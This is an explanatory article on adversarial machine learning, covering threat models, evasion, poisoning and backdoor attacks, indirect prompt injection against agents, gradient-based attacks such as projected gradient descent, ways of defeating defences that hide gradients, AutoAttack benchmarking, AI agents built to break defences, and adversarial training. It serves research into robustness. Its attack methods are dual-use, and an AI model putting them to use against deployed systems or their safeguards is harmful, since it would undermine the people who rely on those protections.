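# Adversarial machine learning and the search for a principled framework for robustness

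## How attacks on machine learning became a research field, and what a guarantee would be

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to make those systems withstand them. The attacker is anyone who deliberately manipulates such a system, such as a spammer who rewords an advertisement until the filter lets it through, a fraudster who splits one large payment into several small ones, or a stranger who hides instructions in a web page that an AI assistant will read. The defender is whoever builds or runs the system. For about twenty years, attackers have mostly been winning. Many defences stopped one particular attack but failed against the next, so researchers began to look for a general method that would tell a defender in advance how much damage an attacker can do. They disagree about what that method should be, and some doubt that it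 exists.

### What test accuracy measures

A machine learning model is a function $f_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters. Take a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes such as "spam" and "legitimate". Its developer collects training data, pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ of an input and its correct class, and chooses a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss small:

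$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

The developer then runs the model on examples it was not trained on. The share it gets right is the test accuracy.

Test accuracy predicts performance in use, provided that the training examples, test examples and future inputs are all independent draws from the same probability distribution, a condition known as "iid" (independent and identically distributed). Under that condition, Hoeffding's inequality gives ordinary machine learning an easily obtained guarantee of sorts. With $m$ test examples, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2mt^2}$. For 10,000 test examples, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

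The guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test set. An attacker who picks inputs because the model gets them wrong is not drawing from that distribution, so the guarantee no longer applies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the difference between its subject and the rest of machine learning, because attackers adapt and change the data to gain something, and the data in use stop resembling the training data.

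### From spam filters to neural networks

Spam was a concrete example of the problem, because spammers can see which messages get through and try again. In January 2004, at the MIT Spam Conference, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning spam filter could defeat another by automatically finding which words to add to a spam email. The same year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues formalized the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary.

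Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek then asked, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), how much an attacker can find out without seeing how the filter works. Their attacker can only submit messages, watch whether each one passes, and look for the easiest change that gets a forbidden message through. For linear classifiers, which add up a weighted score over the features of a message, Lowd and Meek proved that a manageable number of queries is enough to find a change close to the easiest. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a linear filter much less than one might hope.

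*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, a 2006 paper by Marco Barreno and colleagues, mainly contributed a way of classifying attacks. It classifies them by whether the attacker corrupts the training or only probes the finished model, whether the aim is to slip bad inputs past the system or to make it reject so many good ones that nobody can use it, and whether the attacker has a specific target or will settle for any damage. Most later classifications elaborate on these distinctions.

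In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues successfully attacked support vector machines and neural networks, whose boundaries between classes can be curved. This ended the hope of many researchers that only linear models were vulnerable. The attacks used gradients, which measure how a quantity changes when each of its inputs changes slightly. Developers train neural networks using the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. An attacker who knows the model can instead take a gradient with respect to the *input*, then move the input in whatever direction makes the model's answer worse.

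Late in the same year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, reported a similar attack on the deep networks that had just begun to dominate computer vision. Small changes to a photograph could make a network misclassify it. Unlike innocent words added to a spam email, these changes were too small for a person to see, and the network's excellent test accuracy had given no hint of the problem. Images built to fool one network also tended to fool others, so an attacker with no access to a model could train a substitute and use images that fooled it. These findings brought the subject to people who had no interest in spam.

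### Threat models and the main kinds of attack

A threat model states explicitly what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The usual scale of knowledge runs from white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, including its parameters, through gray-box attackers, who have partial knowledge, to black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In 2020, Rios Insua and colleagues considered gray-box attacks the most common in security and white-box attacks almost unheard of, except from insiders. Developers now publish the parameters of many models, and anyone who attacks one of those models is a white-box attacker.

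What the attacker can change takes the form of a perturbation set $S(x)$: all the inputs that the threat model allows the attacker to submit in place of $x$. The standard choice for images lets every pixel move by at most some small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$S(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

It is popular because it is easy to compute with. Rios Insua and colleagues object that it may not describe the threats people face. They point to a printed sticker that fools image classifiers while greatly changing a few pixels and leaving the rest untouched.

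The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary. The first draft was *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). The latest final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive systems, which classify or forecast, from generative ones, which produce text or images. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition for public comment. The draft still organizes attacks by learning method, stage of attack and attacker, and the same main settings recur throughout this work.

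An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The best-known cases are visual. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a classifier mistook for speed limit signs and people whom a high-security system misidentified because of their glasses.

A poisoning attack corrupts the training data. The attacker may want to make the whole model useless or to make it fail on a few chosen inputs. A subtler aim is to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. A backdoored model can pass every ordinary test because the test data do not contain the trigger.

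Privacy attacks extract information from a model's answers without changing them. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers the contents of the training records. In model extraction, the attacker steals the model itself.

In a prompt injection attack on a language model, the attacker places text in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and treat separately the case in which the user is the attacker. Their index lists it under availability, integrity and privacy, because the same planted text can stall a system, falsify its output or make it leak data. A defender therefore can't easily treat these harms one at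 a time.

The new draft differs most in its treatment of agents, models that act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. The 2025 edition gave agents less than a page in a text of about sixty. The 2026 draft makes attacks on agentic systems and the matching countermeasures its focus, and adds a second index for them beside the general one. The shift is reasonable. When an attacker fools an image classifier, the immediate result is a wrong label. When an attacker fools an agent with access to a mailbox, the result may be a sent email. The perturbation set changes character as well: a web page that an agent reads can contain any text whatever, and "each pixel moves by at most $\varepsilon$" has no obvious counterpart there. Comments on the draft close on 18 December 2026, so details may still change. (Readers who open it will find "SI" where earlier editions had "AI".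 As Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, explains, an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace the term, and left the legal definitions alone for now.)

### Two small demonstrations

Rios Insua and colleagues begin their case with two experiments that anyone with a laptop could repeat. For the first they trained a simple convolutional network, the standard kind for images, on a public collection of handwritten digits called MNIST. It read 99% of the digits correctly. They then altered the images with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

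$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

Accuracy fell to 62%. In the example they print, a 2 that still looks like a 2 comes out as a 7.

The figure needs care. The paper gives no value for $\varepsilon$, so nobody can set the 62% beside other results. The attack is also a weak one, a single step in one direction. The quantity a defender would like to know is the robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right when each may be replaced by the worst input in its perturbation set:

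$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(x') = y\}\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Attacks seldom find every bad input, so the accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on the robust accuracy. This network's robust accuracy at the same $\varepsilon$ is at most 62%, and quite possibly far lower.

The second experiment has a more believable attacker. It uses a naive Bayes spam filter, which estimates how likely a message is to be spam from its words, treating each word as separate evidence. This version also weighs how serious each of the two possible mistakes would be. The attacker adds one "good word", common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, to each spam email, and knows nothing about gradients. Over 100 random splits of a public data set, the filter's average accuracy fell from 0.886 to 0.761.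 The false negative rate, which is the share of spam that got through, rose from 0.19 to 0.50. The damage varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for the false negative rate under attack.

The table of results puts the false positive rate, the share of legitimate mail that the filter rejects, at 0.680 both with and without the attack, which cannot be right. At that rate, the filter would handle only 0.32 of legitimate mail correctly, and before the attack it handles 0.81 of spam correctly. Accuracy is a weighted average of these two shares, so it could not exceed 0.81, but the table gives 0.886 before the attack. The decimal point is probably misplaced. The other entries imply that about 40% of the messages were spam, and a false positive rate of 0.068 would then give accuracies of 0.883 before the attack and 0.758 after it, very near the printed ones. The error doesn't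 affect the size of the drop in accuracy, because the attacker never touched the legitimate mail.

### Why good average performance gives no protection

A linear classifier is simple enough to show by hand what goes wrong. Suppose an input has 1,000 features, and the classifier computes the score

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} w_i x_i,$$

answering "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. Let every weight $w_i$ be either $0.01$ or $-0.01$, and take an input whose score is a comfortable 0.5.

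If every feature changes by 0.06, with the direction of each change decided by a coin flip, the changes mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the total is $0.06 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.02, which is small compared with the margin of 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality again, the chance that random changes of this size flip the answer is below $10^{-150}$. An attacker instead lowers each feature that has a positive weight and raises each one that has a negative weight, so that all 1,000 changes lower the score. The score falls by $0.06 \times 0.01 \times 1000 = 0.6$, from 0.5 to $-0.1$, and the answer flips.

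In general, if no feature may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the worst-case change moves the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, while random changes typically move it by $\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. With $d$ weights of equal size, the worst-case movement is $\sqrt{d}$ times the typical random one, which is about 32 times in this example and 1,000 times for an image with a million pixels. Testing with random noise, however extensive, will practically never find such a failure.

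Test accuracy does not reveal this vulnerability to small changes in the input. Suppose the first 100 features of ordinary data are all 0.5 for the "yes" class and all $-0.5$ for the "no" class, and the other 900 are always zero. Classifier A gives all 1,000 features a weight of 0.01, while classifier B gives that weight to the first 100 and ignores the rest. Both score ordinary inputs at 0.5 or $-0.5$ and have 100% test accuracy. But an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can shift A's score by 0.6, enough to reverse every decision, and B's by only 0.06. A's robust accuracy is therefore 0%, and B's is 100%. The extra 900 weights don't affect A's test accuracy because those features are always zero in ordinary data, but an attacker can change them.

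The same arithmetic can also prove robustness. For the input with score 0.5, no change smaller than 0.05 per feature can flip the 1,000-feature classifier's answer, because $0.05 \times 0.01 \times 1000$ is exactly 0.5. This proof covers every allowed change, including those nobody has thought of. It is easy because the worst change to a linear score has a formula. Nobody has such a formula for a large neural network, which causes most of the difficulty in the field.

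### The argument for a framework

Rios Insua and colleagues write that machine learning needs a "principled framework" to guarantee robustness against manipulation, and credit the observation to "Fan et al. (2019)". Their reference list leads to an early version of *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* by Fan, Ma and Zhong (2021), a survey of neural networks for statisticians. Robustness gets three sentences there, in a list of four directions for future work. Fan and colleagues ask researchers to "refine current training practice to enhance robustness in a principled way", and the one work they cite for that request is about interpreting the predictions of neural networks. The passage has no framework in it and no guarantee. Rios Insua and colleagues supplied both, so the citation lends the idea very little support, and it has to stand on its own reasoning. Spelled out, the reasoning goes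 roughly like this:

1. Defenders use learned models in places where somebody gains when the model errs, such as spam filtering, fraud detection and malware detection.
2. Those people can change the model's inputs, its training data or its surroundings, and can often study the defence before they choose how.
3. Accuracy on ordinary test data puts no lower limit on accuracy under such changes.
4. Surviving a set of known attacks shows only that those attacks fail, and new attacks have broken many defences that survived the old ones.
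5. So neither ordinary testing nor a record of past survival tells a defender what an attack not yet tried will do.
6. Where a failure would be costly, a defender needs to know that before putting the model to use.

Conclusion: defenders need a method that starts from a stated threat model and supports a claim about *every* attack within it.

Classifiers A and B establish the third premise, and the first is a safe observation about the world. The rest are open to argument. Anyone who trusts hard testing will say that the fourth premise fails to distinguish good tests from bad ones. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is much better evidence than an old attack run from a software library, and perhaps enough adaptive attacks would be sufficient. A security engineer might dispute the sixth premise: if the system around the model limits what a fooled model can do, failures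 do less harm, and the defender can tolerate not knowing when they will come. Rios Insua and colleagues question the second premise. They think real attackers know much less than the usual mathematics assumes, and that a defender should reason about what an attacker will probably do.

The fact that defenders need such a method does not mean that one is possible, although people tend to draw that conclusion. Some theorists think they can prove that no fully general method is possible. One such proof, which NIST (2026) announced in June, extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and is meant to support constant monitoring and updating.

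### What a guarantee has to state

People in this field use the word "guarantee" for very different claims. Comparing two guarantees requires knowing which attacker each one allows, which property it protects, and how strongly it holds.

A robustness guarantee depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. Classifier B withstands every change of 0.06 per feature but fails completely if the attacker may change features by 0.6. Calling a classifier "robust" is therefore meaningless without specifying the set of allowed perturbations, and a guarantee for one set does not extend beyond it. An image classifier with a proof against small changes to every pixel may still be fooled by the printed sticker. The stage of attack also matters, because a proof about altered inputs normally takes the trained model as given and does not cover poisoning of the training data.

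The property needs as much attention. The most common one is that the output stays the same:

$$f_\theta(x') = f_\theta(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a given input will change the model's output. An empirical defence, by contrast, is supported only by the failure of the attacks tried so far. A certified output can still be wrong: a spam filter that passes every message has a certificate for every message, against any attacker, but is worthless. Researchers therefore count only the test inputs on which the model is both certified and correct, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy to complement the upper bound from attacks. Other settings require different properties. For privacy, the guarantee might limit how much the model's outputs can depend on any one person's record. For an agent, it might be that no document it reads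 can cause it to send a file outside the company, even if the document changes its behaviour in other ways.

Claims also differ in strength. A claim may hold always, with high probability, or on average, and the last two are easy to misread. Anyone making a claim about probability has to say what is random. For the linear classifier above, random changes of 0.06 per feature leave the answer unchanged with probability above $1 - 10^{-150}$, but this guarantees nothing when an attacker picks the changes. A high-probability claim can hold against an attacker if the randomness comes from something the attacker cannot control or predict, such as random numbers that the defender draws afresh for each input.

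An average measure of robustness depends on what it averages over. A Bayesian defender averages over the attacks that seem likely, so the result is only as good as the defender's beliefs about the attacker. Robust accuracy takes the worst case over the attacker's changes to each input, but it still averages over the inputs. That suits a setting where the attacker has to work with whatever input comes along, such as tampering with the road signs on one street. It suits spam filtering badly because the spammer decides which messages to send. A filter with a robust accuracy of 90% leaves one message in ten open to attack, and the spammer can choose to send those.

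## The case for testing: attack every defence as hard as possible

Some researchers think the framework already exists and security engineers have used it for decades. The defender states a threat model, reveals how the defence works, and lets skilled attackers try to break it. If the attackers fail after a serious effort, the defender has reason to trust the defence. In these researchers' view, machine learning's main problem is a lack of discipline, because researchers have been too easily satisfied with their own tests.

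In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) use spam to illustrate the problem. In 2005, spammers began to put their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like the distortion in CAPTCHAs. Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race, in which each side learns only from the other's last move and defenders are unprepared for new attacks. They want designers to repeatedly model the attacker, simulate attacks and fix what fails before deploying a system.

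*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out practical rules for this kind of testing. It treats the threat model as part of the defence, so an attack must stay within that model to refute the defence. Large changes to an image, for example, do not refute a defence whose threat model covers only small ones.

They also adopt Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography under which the defender assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the system works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. For example, the defender may draw new random numbers for each input, but may not add a fixed random vector to every output, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

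Advocates of testing mainly call for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested, because researchers tuned the standard attacks against older defences. The people who built the defence should try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't work.

### Projected gradient descent

In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for the allowed input with the largest loss:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \; \ell(f_\theta(x'), y).$$

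If attackers could solve this exactly, using a loss that is always higher for wrong answers than for right ones, testing would measure robust accuracy, but for large networks they usually can't. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 numbers. Even if each number could only go up or down by the full $\varepsilon$, there would be $2^{3072}$ combinations to try.

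The usual substitute is projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient uphill in small steps:

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has left its allowed range to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
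5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps a hundred times, and check whether the model now gets the input wrong.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}_{S(x)}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \, \ell(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

The method is called "descent" because optimization methods usually minimize something, although here the attacker maximizes. The standard limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 units on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel brightness, which researchers write as $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031. A pixel with value 120 may then take any value from 112 to 128. With steps of 2 units, four upward steps from 120 reach 128. A fifth would reach 130, so the projection returns the pixel to 128.

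The fast gradient sign method, which Rios Insua and colleagues used on handwritten digits, takes one large step. For a linear classifier, this is the best possible attack because the gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so many small steps usually do better. But they may still reach only a local peak, where every small move lowers the loss even though an input elsewhere has a higher loss. Testers therefore often repeat the search from several starting points.

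### Hidden gradients

Projected gradient descent needs a gradient that points in a useful direction. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples, and a small calculation shows how misleading the attack's result can then be.

Rounding a classifier's inputs can make it easier to fool while causing a standard attack to fail. In the earlier linear classifier with 1,000 features, changing each feature by 0.06 lowered the score from 0.5 to $-0.1$. Suppose the developer now rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. If the input's features are already multiples of 0.1, the score stays at 0.5. The rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero, projected gradient descent never leaves its starting point, and the developer reports that the attack failed. But an attacker who moves each feature by 0.06 in the right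 direction pushes it past the halfway mark, and rounding enlarges the change to 0.1. The score then falls by $0.1 \times 0.01 \times 1000 = 1.0$, from 0.5 to $-0.5$.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get past it by computing the score with the rounding in place but taking the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, generalised this trick and tried it, along with two other methods, on defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They examined nine papers that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without proof, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients.

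They found three ways that defences hide gradients. Some defences contain steps, like the rounding, that leave the gradient missing or wrong. Others make random choices, so the gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the next, and the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. A third group runs a long chain of computations in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes, and the attacker replaces the chain with something simpler. The table gives the accuracy each defence kept under the strongest attack. Where a paper combined its defence with adversarial training (training on the worst inputs that can be found), the figure is for the defence without that training.

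| Defence | What hid the gradient | Data | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding each pixel as a row of ones and zeros | Missing or wrong gradient | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detecting attacks by distance to neighbouring inputs | Missing or wrong gradient | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | Missing gradient, randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| Switching off neurons at random | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
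| Resizing and padding the image at random | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| Moving the image towards a more probable one | Long computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Replacing the image with a generated one | Long computation | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Nothing | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| A variant of adversarial training, under smaller changes | Nothing | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The first defence in the table, thermometer encoding, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy under attack, and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

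In the original results, images built to fool a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had only reduced it to 80%. An attacker who knows more can't be weaker, so the white-box search must have been failing. It is just as suspicious when a single-step attack works better than a many-step one, when random guessing finds bad inputs that a gradient-based search missed, or when the model still classifies some images correctly under an attack with no limit on changes, since such an attack could replace the whole image.

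The paper that proposed random resizing dismissed an attack over a larger range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradients over random choices was enough to reduce the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

### Adaptive tests that still failed

After 2018, researchers began routinely testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none of the defences published by 2017 had faced one, but by 2020 nearly all new ones had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether the new defences were any better. They picked thirteen from leading conferences and broke all of them.

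The designs had little in common. One kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, openly aiming to spoil gradients. Others used error-correcting codes, ensembles of deliberately different models, generative classifiers, or statistical tests for suspicious inputs. Most added no robustness, as their accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technique. Their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers, and were usually plain gradient search on a better-chosen loss. The defenders had often taken an "adaptive" attack that broke some earlier defence and reused it without asking what should change. Many had also maximized the wrong loss. A loss is consistent, as Tramèr and colleagues define it, if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can return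 an input that doesn't fool the model. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of every defence. All but one group replied, and those who did accepted that the attacks worked.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen papers to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen defences isn't an estimate of how often defences fail in general. They did, however, fix the list before they knew the results, and they reported every case. By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Defences for language models have fared no better. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) and prompt injection.

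### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If defenders test their own work badly, one remedy is a standard test that has no settings for them to tune. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced such a test, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts the defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four are improved versions of projected gradient descent. The ordinary method uses a fixed step size and can stall if that size is poorly chosen. Both improved versions start with large steps, check progress at set points, and halve the step size when fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss. After each halving, they resume from the best point so far. The two versions use different losses. One uses the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the model is extremely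 confident. A developer can make a model look extremely confident by multiplying all its scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. The other version's loss divides one difference between scores by another, so the constant cancels. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 79.67% under the attack with cross-entropy and 41.16% under the attack with the alternative loss.

The third attack searches for the smallest change that moves an image across a boundary between classes. The fourth, Square Attack, changes parts of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. It doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't stop it by hiding them.

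Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose answers involve no randomness. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported in every case but one, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points in thirteen cases and 30 points in eight. Accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero for one model for handwritten digits. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defence, but said it was not the ultimate attack.

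RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes it as covering more than 120 models and listing the best-known result for each beside its AutoAttack score. The best-known result can correct the AutoAttack score when an adaptive attack lowers a model's accuracy further.

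A standard test is convenient, which also tempts people to stop there. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a randomized defence that uses no adversarial training. It calls its test adaptive, but the test is AutoAttack with gradients averaged over 20 random draws, which adapts the attack to randomness in general and not to this specific design. Given the record of randomized defences, attackers should treat the figure as a starting point. Other papers run only part of the standard test. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of the four attacks on a quarter of the test images, with 40 steps instead of 100, and acknowledged that this would miss some borderline images.

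Even the full test has a more basic weakness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high AutoAttack score alone can't show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. They combined attacks from a larger pool and matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models when the threat model limited the change to each pixel. They also found that rankings depend heavily on the chosen $\varepsilon$. When the threat model instead limited the overall size of the change, varying $\varepsilon$ moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places. Biggio and Roli, both on that team, had long recommended plotting accuracy against the size of the attack for this reason. The larger pool gives a better test, but an attack from outside it could still lower every score.

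### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own attack. Five years later, some of the same researchers built *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) to test how well AI agents could devise such attacks. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences of image classifiers and found 51 implementations they could run. They added 24 that a teaching course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and may also receive the paper. It succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half of what it was on unaltered images.

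In the version of March 2025, the best agent on real research code broke 11 of the 51 defences. The agent worked through four tasks in order, so the failures are easy to locate:

| Task | Defences that got this far |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make projected gradient descent work | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 20 came at the first task, before any attack had begun. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Much of the protection therefore came from bad or outdated code. In other cases the agents failed because gradients were hidden, so some of the difficulty was real.

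The figures had risen by the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* that summer (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences by itself, and several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the teaching versions. A break here is weaker evidence against a defence than one in a research paper, because the benchmark may run a simplified or poorly tuned copy of the defence. But these models are more than a year old and current ones are much more capable, so agents today could probably break considerably more. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new algorithms for attacking language models that beat the existing ones and worked across different models and tasks.

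These results undermine the old conclusion about automation. AutoAttack is automatic because it runs the same attacks on every defence, while an agent can read a defence's code and adapt. Attempts in the March version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so anyone who proposes a defence or wants to break one can afford an adaptive attack. When an agent fails, someone still has to check why, because an agent that stopped when it could not load a library has not tested the defence.

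### What a failed attack can establish

The central objection to all of this is that testing can refute a defence but can't establish one. Let $A$ be the set of attacks that testers have tried on $m$ test inputs. Then, for those inputs,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(a(x_i)) = y_i\}.$$

Another attack can only lower the right-hand side or leave it unchanged, and the defender can't tell from the formula how much further it could fall. Because an attacker needs only one method that works, the defender needs to know that none does, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call a "negative goal".

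Testing a defence against more attacks also doesn't produce a margin of error, as testing on more examples does for ordinary accuracy. Somebody will design the next attack because the earlier ones failed, so it won't be a random draw from past attacks.

Biggio and Roli give an example from 2013. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive attack they could think of got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear classifier. They suspected that the nonlinearity protected the classifier, but their attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues to show that such PDF detectors were vulnerable.

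Testing sometimes comes close to the true robust accuracy, but only a proof can show that it has. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test a digit classifier whose developers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 93.96%, so the developers' test had overestimated robust accuracy by at least 2.42 points. The developers had also proved that robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, so the true value is within 0.64 points of AutoAttack's result.

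Defenders of testing can reply that mature security fields have the same uncertainty. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, but people came to trust RSA encryption, which depends on that difficulty, because mathematicians had tried for decades to find a fast method and failed. Nasr and colleagues write that in computer security and cryptography, a defence counts as robust if the strongest human attackers, with plenty of computing power, can't reliably get past it. Failed attacks are also far better evidence of robustness than passing ordinary tests. A million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues calculate, while someone looking for the fault may find it in an afternoon.

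The reply is right about what failed attacks can do in principle, but most defences in machine learning have never survived anything comparable. Nicholas Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, recorded every keystroke of an attack on a defence from a major security conference. The attack used modifications of well-known methods and took two and a half hours from first reading the code, which Carlini calls a typical amount of time. Cryptographers also concentrate their efforts on a few public designs, while there are hundreds of defences for image classifiers, and many are hard to run. The AutoAdvExBench team found 211 suitable papers with public code but could get only 46 to work. A defence that outsiders can't run may remain unbroken for years, but that doesn't make it more credible.

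Cryptography and adversarial machine learning also have different standards for success. A cipher that exposed one message in four would be useless, but *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* presents 76.63% robust accuracy as an advance, even though the model misclassifies almost one image in four under existing attacks.

The comparison works best for adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for it in 2018. Two years later, AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of the best-known CIFAR-10 model of this kind from the 47.04% its developers had reported to 44.04%, while other defences lost all of their robust accuracy. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts the method among the few that withstand adaptive attacks, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and that its protection doesn't carry over to other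 threat models. Years of failed attacks are evidence for this method, and for the CIFAR-10 model they support a robust accuracy of about 44% against changes of at most 8 units per pixel.

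## The case for training against the worst allowed input

Adversarial training held up in the tests that broke most other defences, as the researchers who developed its best-known version had expected. They first defined what a robust model would have to achieve, then trained a model to achieve it, rather than starting from a technique that stops a known attack.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that the defender first fix the perturbation set $S(x)$ and then solve

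$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed input with the largest loss, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep that loss small on average. Ordinary training is the special case in which $S(x)$ contains only $x$. The approach belongs to robust optimization, the study of decisions that perform well in the worst case, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work around 1940.

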